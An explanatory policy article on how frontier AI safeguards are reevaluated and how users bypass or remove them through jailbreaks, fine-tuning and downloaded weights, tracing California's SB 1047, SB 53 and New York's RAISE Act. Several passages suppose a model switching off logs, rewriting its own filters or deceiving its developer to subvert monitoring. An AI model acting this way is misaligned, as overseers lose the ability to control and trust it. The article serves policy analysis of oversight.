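# Periodic Reevaluation of Frontier AI Safeguards: Keeping Users from Removing or Bypassing Them

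## What is the duty, and what are the safeguards it protects?

Periodic reevaluation of AI safeguards means repeatedly checking, for as long as a model is in use, whether the measures that keep people from using it to cause serious harm are still adequate, and changing them where they are not. Some laws, bills and company policies make this a duty for the developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, as distinct from anyone who uses, hosts or modifies it. The harms are mostly large ones, such as help with biological or chemical weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure.

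Suppose a developer reviews such a model in January. Testers spend several weeks trying to get weapons advice out of it and fail, so the developer puts it on sale. By autumn, the developer has connected the model to a web browser, let it run code, and trained it further on long technical tasks. Some users have also found a jailbreak, an input that bypasses the model's safeguards, and are sharing it on a forum. The January review is still good evidence about how the January model, without those tools, held up against those testers and the tricks they knew, but it is weak evidence about the autumn model, even if everyone did the work properly.

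Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Before launch, according to a statement by Anthropic (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole range of prohibited requests. On 12 June, within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company shut the model off for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak it. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, a program that screens for prohibited content. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The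 testing before launch had covered a set of safeguards that Anthropic later changed.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it changes the weights. Ordinary software surrounds the weights, including the chat page, the login, the filters and the logs. Whether a safeguard is in the weights or the software determines how someone could remove it. Undoing one in the weights takes fine-tuning or some other change to the weights, while removing one in the software takes only control of the computer that runs the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between safeguards that training builds into the model's parameters and external ones that operate while the model runs.

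Training-data filtering is the earliest safeguard. Before training, the developer uses keyword filters and automated classifiers to remove documents on, say, weapons development, so that the model never learns what they contain. The safeguard is in the model's weights, which lack that knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of frontier developers, lists its weaknesses. Much of the relevant science is dual-use, so the material on pathogens that could help an attacker also helps vaccine designers. A model can also develop a dangerous ability by combining information from harmless-looking sources that no filter would catch. And a user can supply the missing knowledge later, in a prompt or by fine-tuning. A related technique, "unlearning", is meant to remove knowledge after training, though modest fine-tuning on a small dataset may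 restore it.

Trained refusals are also stored in the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, then rewards it for answers that human or AI graders prefer. Refusals are comparatively fragile because this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capability intact. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo them.

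Input and output classifiers are part of the software around the main model. A classifier is usually a second model that reads what the user sends and what the main model writes, and it can stop an answer partway through. A probe is a kind of classifier that needs less computing power and reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. Probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model, so a routine update can weaken this safeguard even if no one attacks it. Classifiers also block some legitimate work by mistake. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to curb such false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Reevaluation can therefore loosen a safeguard as well as tighten it. Only a new test can show whether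 a change like this also makes real misuse easier.

Account monitoring also uses software, along with human reviewers. The developer keeps logs, looks for patterns that a classifier judging one exchange at a time would miss, sends doubtful cases to the reviewers and closes accounts. Much of this happens after the model has answered, so monitoring is better at limiting repeated misuse than at preventing a single success. Users also lose some privacy, because someone may read what they wrote.

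Access limits restrict who can use a model and for what. A developer can check identities, release a model to small groups first, or keep the least restricted version for vetted customers. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. Developers can also limit what the model itself can do, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it runs code.

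Developers stack these layers because each sometimes fails. A reviewer therefore needs to test them individually to locate weaknesses and together to see what an attacker would face. Three of the five (classifiers, account monitoring and access limits) work only on computers that the developer or a partner controls.

### Removal and bypass

A user bypasses a safeguard by getting a prohibited result while the safeguard is still in place, usually through a jailbreak. The price of a jailbreak varies a good deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests in which two of four leading models withstood the attacks, while the other two were jailbroken for under $300 each. Removing a safeguard means changing the model or the software around it so that the safeguard no longer exists. A developer that learns of a bypass can often repair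 the damage, as Anthropic did with its July classifier, but it cannot restore safeguards that someone has removed from a copy on their own machine.

Which safeguards users can remove depends on their access to the model. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models released with all their code and data. Three kinds of access matter most for removing safeguards.

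A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a partner, so users never hold the weights. People normally use it by typing into a chat application or by having their own programs send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Some developers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer's servers train a modified copy of the model on them. The customer can use that copy but never possesses it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

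| Kind of access | What users may be able to bypass | What users may be able to remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat or API use | Trained refusals, classifiers, account monitoring and access limits; data filtering, if the prompt supplies the missing knowledge | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Everything in the row above, plus any checks on the examples that customers upload | Trained refusals; data filtering, if the new examples restore what the filter took out |
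| Downloaded weights | Trained refusals and data filtering, through the prompt | Classifiers, account monitoring and access limits, immediately; trained refusals and data filtering, by further training |

The middle row is easy to overlook because the developer still hosts the model and can monitor its traffic, but customers can change the weights. When a developer opens a fine-tuning service, customers could therefore remove the trained refusals, even though the original model is unchanged. A review that covered only chat use does not address this new risk.

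Anyone who downloads a model's weights can trivially disable its external filters, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which also reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch off safeguards. Safeguards differ in tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to disable them, and data filtering seems to hold up better than defences that developers add after training.

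A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. A hosting site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines keep working.

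If a hosted model's weights were stolen, the model would immediately move to the bottom row of the table, without any of the preparation a responsible developer makes before publishing weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### How a review goes stale

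The risk that remains once safeguards are in place depends on how hard they are to defeat and how much harm the model can help someone do after defeating them. A change in either can make a review out of date.

A safeguard failure can do more harm as a model becomes more capable, even if the refusals and classifiers are as strong as before. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the recent improvement in AI models has come from post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its initial and most expensive training run. Post-training includes fine-tuning for particular tasks and teaching a model to spend more computing power on an answer. Extra software, or scaffolding, adds further capability by connecting the model to search engines, calculators or a computer's files, and customers can write it themselves. A model can therefore become considerably more capable within a year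 while keeping its name and its original training run. A jailbreak that produced a vague paragraph in January might, by autumn, produce a working plan and an agent to carry out parts of it.

Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. When a developer cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its argument for releasing the model depends on the safeguards.

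Safeguards can also become easier to defeat while the model itself stays the same. In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that work and train the model to resist them. Because this training needs specific examples, it offers less protection against attacks nobody had thought of at the time, and attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues mention an effort that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they describe a cat-and-mouse game between developers and attackers. Attack success rates have been falling but remain fairly high. The Frontier Model Forum includes monitoring throughout deployment among its assessment methods because safeguards can degrade as attackers develop new ways around them.

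The dispute over Fable 5 was about the difference between these questions. Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but after reviewing a demonstration it argued that the harm was slight, because the technique had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known, and other publicly available models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had a product to defend, and outsiders had little to weigh its judgement against because the government's letter gave no details of its own concern. Still, Anthropic was right to focus on what the bypass made possible, since a rule concerned with serious harm would have to take that into account. If any successful bypass counted as failure, Fable 5's June safeguards would fail, and probably every other developer's would too, since Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

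### What gets reviewed: a document, a model or a safeguard

Laws and policies that call for periodic review do not all mean a review of the same thing.

Some people use "reevaluation" to mean reviewing a safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Reviewing a framework means checking whether its thresholds and procedures still make sense, which a committee can do without running the model.

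Reviewing a model means testing what it can do, for instance whether it could now give substantial help to someone making a chemical weapon. To review a safeguard, testers attack it and record what got through and how much effort that took. An early draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, focused on safeguards and would have required developers to reevaluate them so that neither the model nor its users could remove or bypass them.

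A developer can do one of these and neglect the others. It might revise its framework every year but leave a classifier untested for eighteen months. Or it might attack its classifiers every week but never check whether the model has acquired a dangerous skill that those classifiers do not cover.

In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer tests a model's capabilities first and has to assess its safeguards only if the model crosses a threshold. If the capability test misses something, or if the developer last ran it before the model got its new tools, the developer may never have to assess the safeguards.

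## Where did the duty come from, and what did its wording require?

The duty to reevaluate safeguards was already in SB 1047 when State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The duty appears in section 22603(e) of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). A developer had to "periodically reevaluate" its procedures, policies, protections, capabilities and safeguards. It had to take account of the "growing capabilities of covered models" and reevaluate "as is reasonably necessary" to keep both the model and its users from being able to "remove or bypass" these measures.

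The wording stayed almost unchanged through four months and six rounds of amendment. On 20 June the Assembly cut it to a single line about annual reevaluation. The Legislature passed that shorter version in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no developer had to comply with either version. The longer version is still worth examining, because anyone drafting a similar duty has to decide who owes it, how often they must carry it out, whom it guards against, and whether trying hard is enough to satisfy it.

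### The clause, phrase by phrase

The duty fell on the developer of a "covered model". In the bill's February version, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or one likely to perform about as well. By June, the computing power also had to cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 18 June. It put 10^26 operations at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, so the duty would have begun with the next generation of models.

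The February text left some doubt about who counted as the developer. Its definition covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, which might have included a company that owned a modified copy. By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) placed the duty on the developer of a "nonderivative" covered model, in practice the organisation that trained the original.

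"Periodically" set no interval, so the developer could decide when to reevaluate its safeguards. The drafters did set deadlines elsewhere in the same section, which called for a yearly review of the developer's safety protocol, a yearly certificate of compliance and a report within 72 hours of a safety incident. The certificate provided an indirect check on reevaluation because it covered the whole section and a senior officer had to sign it. A developer that had not looked at its safeguards since launch would have had trouble finding someone to sign.

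The bill defined none of the five listed terms, but most have an obvious source elsewhere in section 22603. "Protections" were the cybersecurity measures against theft and misuse of the model. "Procedures" and "policies" probably meant the written safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework) and the tests it specified. "Safeguards" were the measures a developer needed before release to stop people from using the model to cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

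"Capabilities" is the confusing word in the list. Section 22603 required developers to implement the capability to shut the model down promptly, so in the list the word refers to something the developer can do. A few words later, in "growing capabilities of covered models", it refers to what models can do. A developer would therefore have had to recheck its security and shutdown capability along with its filters and refusals. Testing what the model could now do was not on the list, and became part of the duty only because the developer had to take growing capabilities into account.

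The wording refers to "covered models" in the plural, so reevaluation had to reflect the progress of covered models in general, whereas the yearly review of the protocol dealt with changes in "the covered model", meaning the developer's own. This makes sense, because a stronger model from another company might help an attacker find jailbreaks for an older one whose weights had not changed. The drafters also assumed that capabilities would grow, so a developer that reported no change year after year would have been expected to explain why.

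The drafts had a gap similar to the one in company frameworks that test safeguards only after a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer that could show in advance that its model had no hazardous capability, and would not come close to one, was exempt from most of section 22603. (This was a "positive safety determination" in the February text and a "limited duty exemption" by June.) Such a developer would have had few measures under the section to reevaluate. Under the bill, whether the exemption was reasonable depended on the risks and testing weaknesses that other developers or standards bodies had identified by the time of release, so a danger first recognised a year later would not have made it unreasonable.

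The last phrase, "the covered model or its users", covers a model that acts on its own as well as users. Other passages show that the drafters had such a model in mind. The February definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, and the bill barred developers from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A coding agent with access to its developer's systems could switch off a log or rewrite a filter. Jailbreak testing would not reveal this, so testers would have to give the model the opportunity and watch what it did.

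The bill did not define "users". The word seems to include someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. It would not ordinarily include a thief who stole the weights, and the cybersecurity protections dealt with theft separately. If people who download a model are users, the clause was meant to stop them from removing safeguards on machines the developer could not reach. The drafters knew that safeguards could be removed. Their definition of a "posttraining modification" included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model", and developers had to account for such modifications when they tested for hazardous capabilities.

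### A duty to succeed or a duty to try?

Section 22603(e) contains some language that requires a result and some that requires effort. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday owes a result, and has failed if it arrives on Saturday, however hard the courier tried. A surgeon owes the patient skill and care, and has not broken that duty merely because the patient dies.

The words "ensure" and "cannot" seem to require a developer to guarantee that nobody can get around its safeguards. On this reading, a single working bypass is a breach.

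The grammar better supports reading the duty as one of effort. The clause required developers to reevaluate, and "as is reasonably necessary" governed how often and how thoroughly they did so. The purpose of this work was to keep anyone from removing or bypassing the safeguards. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis of the March version, also described the duty as an activity: "a continuing responsibility on developers to periodically reevaluate".

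The surrounding text supports the same reading. Before release, developers had to implement "reasonable safeguards" and refrain from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". The June version called for "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It would be odd to accept less than practical certainty about whether a model was dangerous while requiring complete certainty that nobody could jailbreak it. The result reading would also probably have put every developer in breach from the day of release.

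The wording is therefore better read as a duty of effort, though a demanding one. How much effort is reasonable depends partly on its purpose, which here was to leave users no way around the safeguards. A developer that knew of a bypass and did nothing could not have defended itself by showing that it had carried out its reviews on schedule.

Suppose a developer finishes a careful review on Monday, after outside testers have spent six weeks attacking its filters. On Tuesday a user posts a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with chemical weapons. If the clause required a result, namely safeguards that users can't bypass, the developer was in breach on both days, because the jailbreak would also have worked on Monday. The quality of the review would make no difference, which is strange for a clause whose main verb is "reevaluate".

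If the clause required effort, the developer has probably complied as of Monday, provided that competent testers could have missed the attack. One way to judge that, based on the bill's test for exemptions, is to check whether another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards body, had already found the weakness. If a rival had published the same jailbreak in the spring, Monday's review was not very careful. The duty starts again on Tuesday because another look at the safeguards is now "reasonably necessary", and the developer cannot wait for its next scheduled review.

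Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 in June 2026 was close to this example. The company shut the model off and returned it to service nineteen days later with a new classifier. The jailbreak alone would breach a duty of result. Whether the company breached a duty of effort would depend on whether its testers should have found the technique before launch, how serious the harm could have been, and what the company did in those nineteen days.

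### How the purpose dropped out

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the introduced bill to the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor. The reevaluation clause changed substantially only once.

| Version | Reevaluation clause | Related provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February (introduced) | "Periodically", with the purpose stated | Annual certificate signed by a senior officer; outside audits "as appropriate" |
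| 5 June | The same, for developers of original models only | Annual certificate under penalty of perjury; "reasonable assurance" falls short of certainty |
| 20 June | "Annually", with no purpose stated | Certificate from an accredited outside auditor, starting in 2028 |
| 3 July | No change | Full annual audit by an outsider, starting in 2028 |
| 22 August and 3 September (enrolled) | No change | Audit starts in 2026; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; perjury penalty gone |

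The word "annually" came from the Assembly privacy committee, which proposed it in place of "periodically" in its amendments for the 18 June hearing. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Bill Text* marks changes from the previous version but prints the shortened clause as existing text, so the 20 June amendments must have removed the stated purpose.

The change seems to have attracted little attention. The committee's summary of the bill runs to 26 numbered points and leaves out the reevaluation duty, though it mentions the annual review of the protocol. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's sponsors wrote after the August amendments, still said that developers must "periodically reevaluate" their safeguards. The cut fits a pattern in the bill's wording. In February a developer claiming an exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous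 capability. By June it needed only "reasonable assurance", and by late August the bill used "reasonable care" throughout. The drafters may have removed the clause because its aim, to "ensure" users "cannot" do something, no longer matched this wording, but that is a guess from the timing.

In the enrolled bill, section 22603(d) required developers only to "annually reevaluate" the same five things. Anyone can tell whether a developer has met a yearly deadline, whereas "periodically" invites argument. The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, 2024). The auditor would have assessed the steps the developer had taken to comply, identified any failures, and examined its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had enough authority. The developer would have published a redacted report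 and given the Attorney General the full text on request. The state did not have to issue binding rules for these audits until 2027, so auditors would have spent the first year without them.

The February bill already required an annual certificate with a senior officer's signature and an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm, so the annual statement of compliance was not new, though it is often counted among the gains. The officer now also had to describe how he or she had checked the company's compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests performed. The June amendments closed a gap in the earlier drafts by abolishing the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so the statement and the reevaluation now applied to every covered model.

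The drawback was that the enrolled bill no longer specified what a reevaluation was supposed to find out. Under the February wording, an auditor could have asked whether the developer had done enough to learn if users could bypass its filters. An auditor using the enrolled wording could confirm that a reevaluation had happened within the year, but would have to look elsewhere for a standard for judging its quality. The clause also no longer mentioned the model as a possible threat to its own safeguards, or the progress of other companies' models.

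Section 22603(a)(6) partly made up for this. It required developers to review the safety and security protocol every year in light of what the model could now do and of "industry best practices". But this was only a review of a document, and new attack techniques would enter it only once they had affected what the industry regarded as good practice.

In the Monday and Tuesday example, the enrolled clause would have required nothing further for a year, so other parts of the bill would have had to deal with Tuesday's jailbreak. The bill treated a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and gave the developer 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General. The bill also prohibited making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. If the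 jailbreak was serious enough, that prohibition could well have forced the developer to fix the model or shut it down.

After the August amendments, a developer could not have been fined just for skipping its annual reevaluation. The July version had allowed civil penalties for any violation from 2026 onwards. According to Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), the amendments limited them to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that used $100 million worth. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order a developer that skipped its reevaluation to comply.

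The reevaluation might have mattered more as evidence after something had gone wrong. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer could have pointed to a thorough reevaluation as evidence of that rigor, but would have had trouble explaining a perfunctory one. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi argued that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency, and the annual duties do look strongest as transparency measures.

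### Copies the developer cannot control

The strongest technical objection in 2024 concerned people who modify a model after its release. SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for many modified copies, up to a limit on how much further training others had done. The Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill, noted that the original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model even after extensive fine-tuning by others, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

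The committee supported its doubt with a rough calculation. Leaked figures, which it admitted might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. By that estimate, a customer could start to change a model with one sixty-five-millionth of the text used to train it. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, and the figures don't show how much text it would take to undo a safeguard. But they make it hard to see how a developer could vouch for copies that other people had trained much further. The committee proposed letting a state agency adjust the limit from 2027 as evidence came in, which only postponed the problem.

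MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported a related complaint from open-source developers, who worried that only the developer of a closed model could carry out a "full shutdown". In the 5 June version, the sponsors responded by exempting models released under licences open to anyone. The committee's amendments then limited shutdown to copies "controlled by a developer". The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

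The August amendments addressed the broader criticism that developers would have to make guarantees that nobody could make. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Calvin, the Fund's senior policy counsel, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the move to "reasonable care" recognised that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. In their summary, the sponsors also pointed out that ordinary negligence law already required people to take reasonable care, so developers would take on little new obligation.

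Calvin also discussed bad actors who modify a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be liable.

These concessions were substantial, and they refuted the claim that the bill demanded a guarantee. They gave less relief to a developer that publishes the weights of a leading model. If that model is better than anything else an attacker could get, it probably does materially enable the harm, and the developer must show that it took reasonable care. The enrolled bill limited the duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reports to copies under the developer's control, but it did not limit the duty to take care over safeguards or the ban on releasing a model if it or its copies posed an unreasonable risk.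 If a model was sufficiently dangerous and anyone could remove its safeguards, the only careful choice might have been to keep the weights private. Critics who worried that the bill would discourage open release therefore had a point about its likely effect, even after the sponsors had answered their argument that it demanded the impossible.

The annual reevaluation had no exception for uncontrolled copies either. It covered every safeguard the section required, including any that were supposed to keep working in downloaded copies. A developer could have found out that such a safeguard had failed but could not have repaired it in copies other people already held.

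### The veto

The main opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, but they had little success in the Legislature. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, with the full reevaluation clause still in it. The Assembly approved the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

The amendments had persuaded at least one of the developers the bill would have covered. In an August letter to Newsom, quoted in a news report that techyes reposted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs".

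Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), his stated objection was to which models the bill covered. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This argument was about the $100 million threshold and applied equally to every duty in the bill. Newsom did not claim that developers would be unable to reevaluate their safeguards, or that they should not have to.

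He then asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025.

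## What do United States laws and bills require now?

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require the largest developers to review their safety frameworks every year, but neither requires them to check whether users can still get around the safeguards, unless a developer's own framework promises such checks. SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

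Most of New York's RAISE Act matches California's SB 53. In December 2025, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was proposing to replace the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's, word for word. The final laws are nearly identical on frameworks and on what counts as an incident.

### Who has to comply

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold SB 1047 used. The count includes any fine-tuning the developer does afterwards. An organisation that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. According to Fisher Phillips, California's Department of Technology has to review these definitions every year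 from 2027.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model. The report's basic contents include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

The fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a leading model with investors' money, but had too little revenue to count as large, would have the same duty to report an incident as Google but could not be fined under the penalty clause for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

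### A yearly review of a document

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE amendments (Senate bill S. 8828) list ten topics that the framework must cover, and DLA Piper (2025) describes much the same list for California. Several topics concern safeguards, called "mitigations" in the laws. The developer must describe how it applies them in light of its capability tests, how it reviews whether they are adequate when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether they work. It must also describe how it revisits the framework and what would prompt an update.

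These provisions require developers to describe their practices but let them choose what those practices are. New York's wording is slightly firmer, since a framework there has to explain "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's has to explain how the developer "approaches" it. Both states tie the review of safeguards to the decision to deploy. A framework that provides for one check before launch and none afterwards seems to cover every topic on the list.

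A developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework every year. It doesn't have to make changes if it finds none are needed, although Brookings describes the frameworks as reviewed and updated every year. The review doesn't require anyone to run the model, and the developer decides what to consider, whereas SB 1047 tied its yearly review to the model's current capabilities and industry best practice.

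The duty to comply with the framework is stronger. If a developer's framework says that outside testers will attack its classifiers every quarter, and the developer skips a quarter, it has broken its own framework and the Attorney General can sue. A developer that writes only that it will reassess its safeguards "as needed" has probably complied even if it does nothing for a year. The laws therefore make a company's promise to retest legally binding, which is a real gain over a voluntary policy, but they also give its lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

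A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework. If the change is a "material modification", the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. California's law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper notes, and neither does New York's. Ending quarterly test attacks on the classifiers would surely qualify, but running them every five months instead might not. No official has to approve the justification, but both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew its filters were failing would risk breaking these laws if it justified fewer tests by saying the filters worked well.

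Only one provision is triggered by a change in the model itself. When a large developer deploys "a substantially modified version" of a model, it must publish a new transparency report by the deployment date, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. In the earlier example of the model reviewed in January, the further training by autumn may well be a substantial modification. The added web browser arguably is not, because the underlying model stays the same. The jailbreak that users were sharing on a forum would not trigger a report, because it did not change the model. The developer also has considerable discretion, because its own framework sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial.

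The shortest interval in either law applies to developers' internal use of frontier models, which the public may never have used. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. This requirement addresses the risk that a model gets around its own developer's oversight, which jailbreak tests on the public product would miss.

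### A jailbreak is not an incident

Both laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

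A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A developer has no incident to report if a user posts a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons but nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning is not an incident either if the developer permitted the fine-tuning, because the change to the weights is then authorized. Under SB 1047, a serious enough jailbreak could have been reportable before anyone was hurt.

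SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. By the company's account, the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws, which would not have been reportable. Anthropic's two defences were that the flaws were already known and that other companies' models could find them too. The first would have helped, because the laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form. The second would not have fitted this exclusion, because the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model.

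An early draft of SB 1047 guarded against both the model and its users, but current laws explicitly address only the model. A developer's framework must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and a model that deceives its developer can cause a reportable incident even if no one is injured. No equivalent provision covers users. The closest is a requirement that developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or theft, which concerns intruders more than customers.

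A developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### What New York gave up and what it added

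The New York Legislature passed its own, stricter bill in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the Legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments repealed and replaced the original article.

The 2025 bill would have required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model and barred them from deploying one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law contains neither rule. The bill would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, which matters for reevaluation because later testers need to know what earlier ones did. The yearly review would have had to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in best practice. Fines could have reached $10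 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The greatest loss for bypass and removal was in the definition of a safety incident. The 2025 bill, like SB 1047, included critical failures of technical or administrative controls, including controls that limit people's ability to modify a model. Such a failure had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur first. A serious jailbreak could have met that test, as could a fine-tuning service that let customers remove a model's refusals.

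The amendments widened the law in one respect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original applied to models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, and that the final version dropped this condition. The amendments also created an office, which Davis Polk describes as still unnamed, within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will receive incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use, publish a yearly report from 2028, and charge large developers for its running costs. Each large developer must also file a statement with the office every two years that covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

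The office's power to make rules could matter more than its filing duties. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information after an incident and the frameworks themselves. The office could plausibly use this power to require reports of serious bypasses, or of the date and result of each developer's last safeguard test. A power to require reporting seems less likely to let the office order a developer to run a test.

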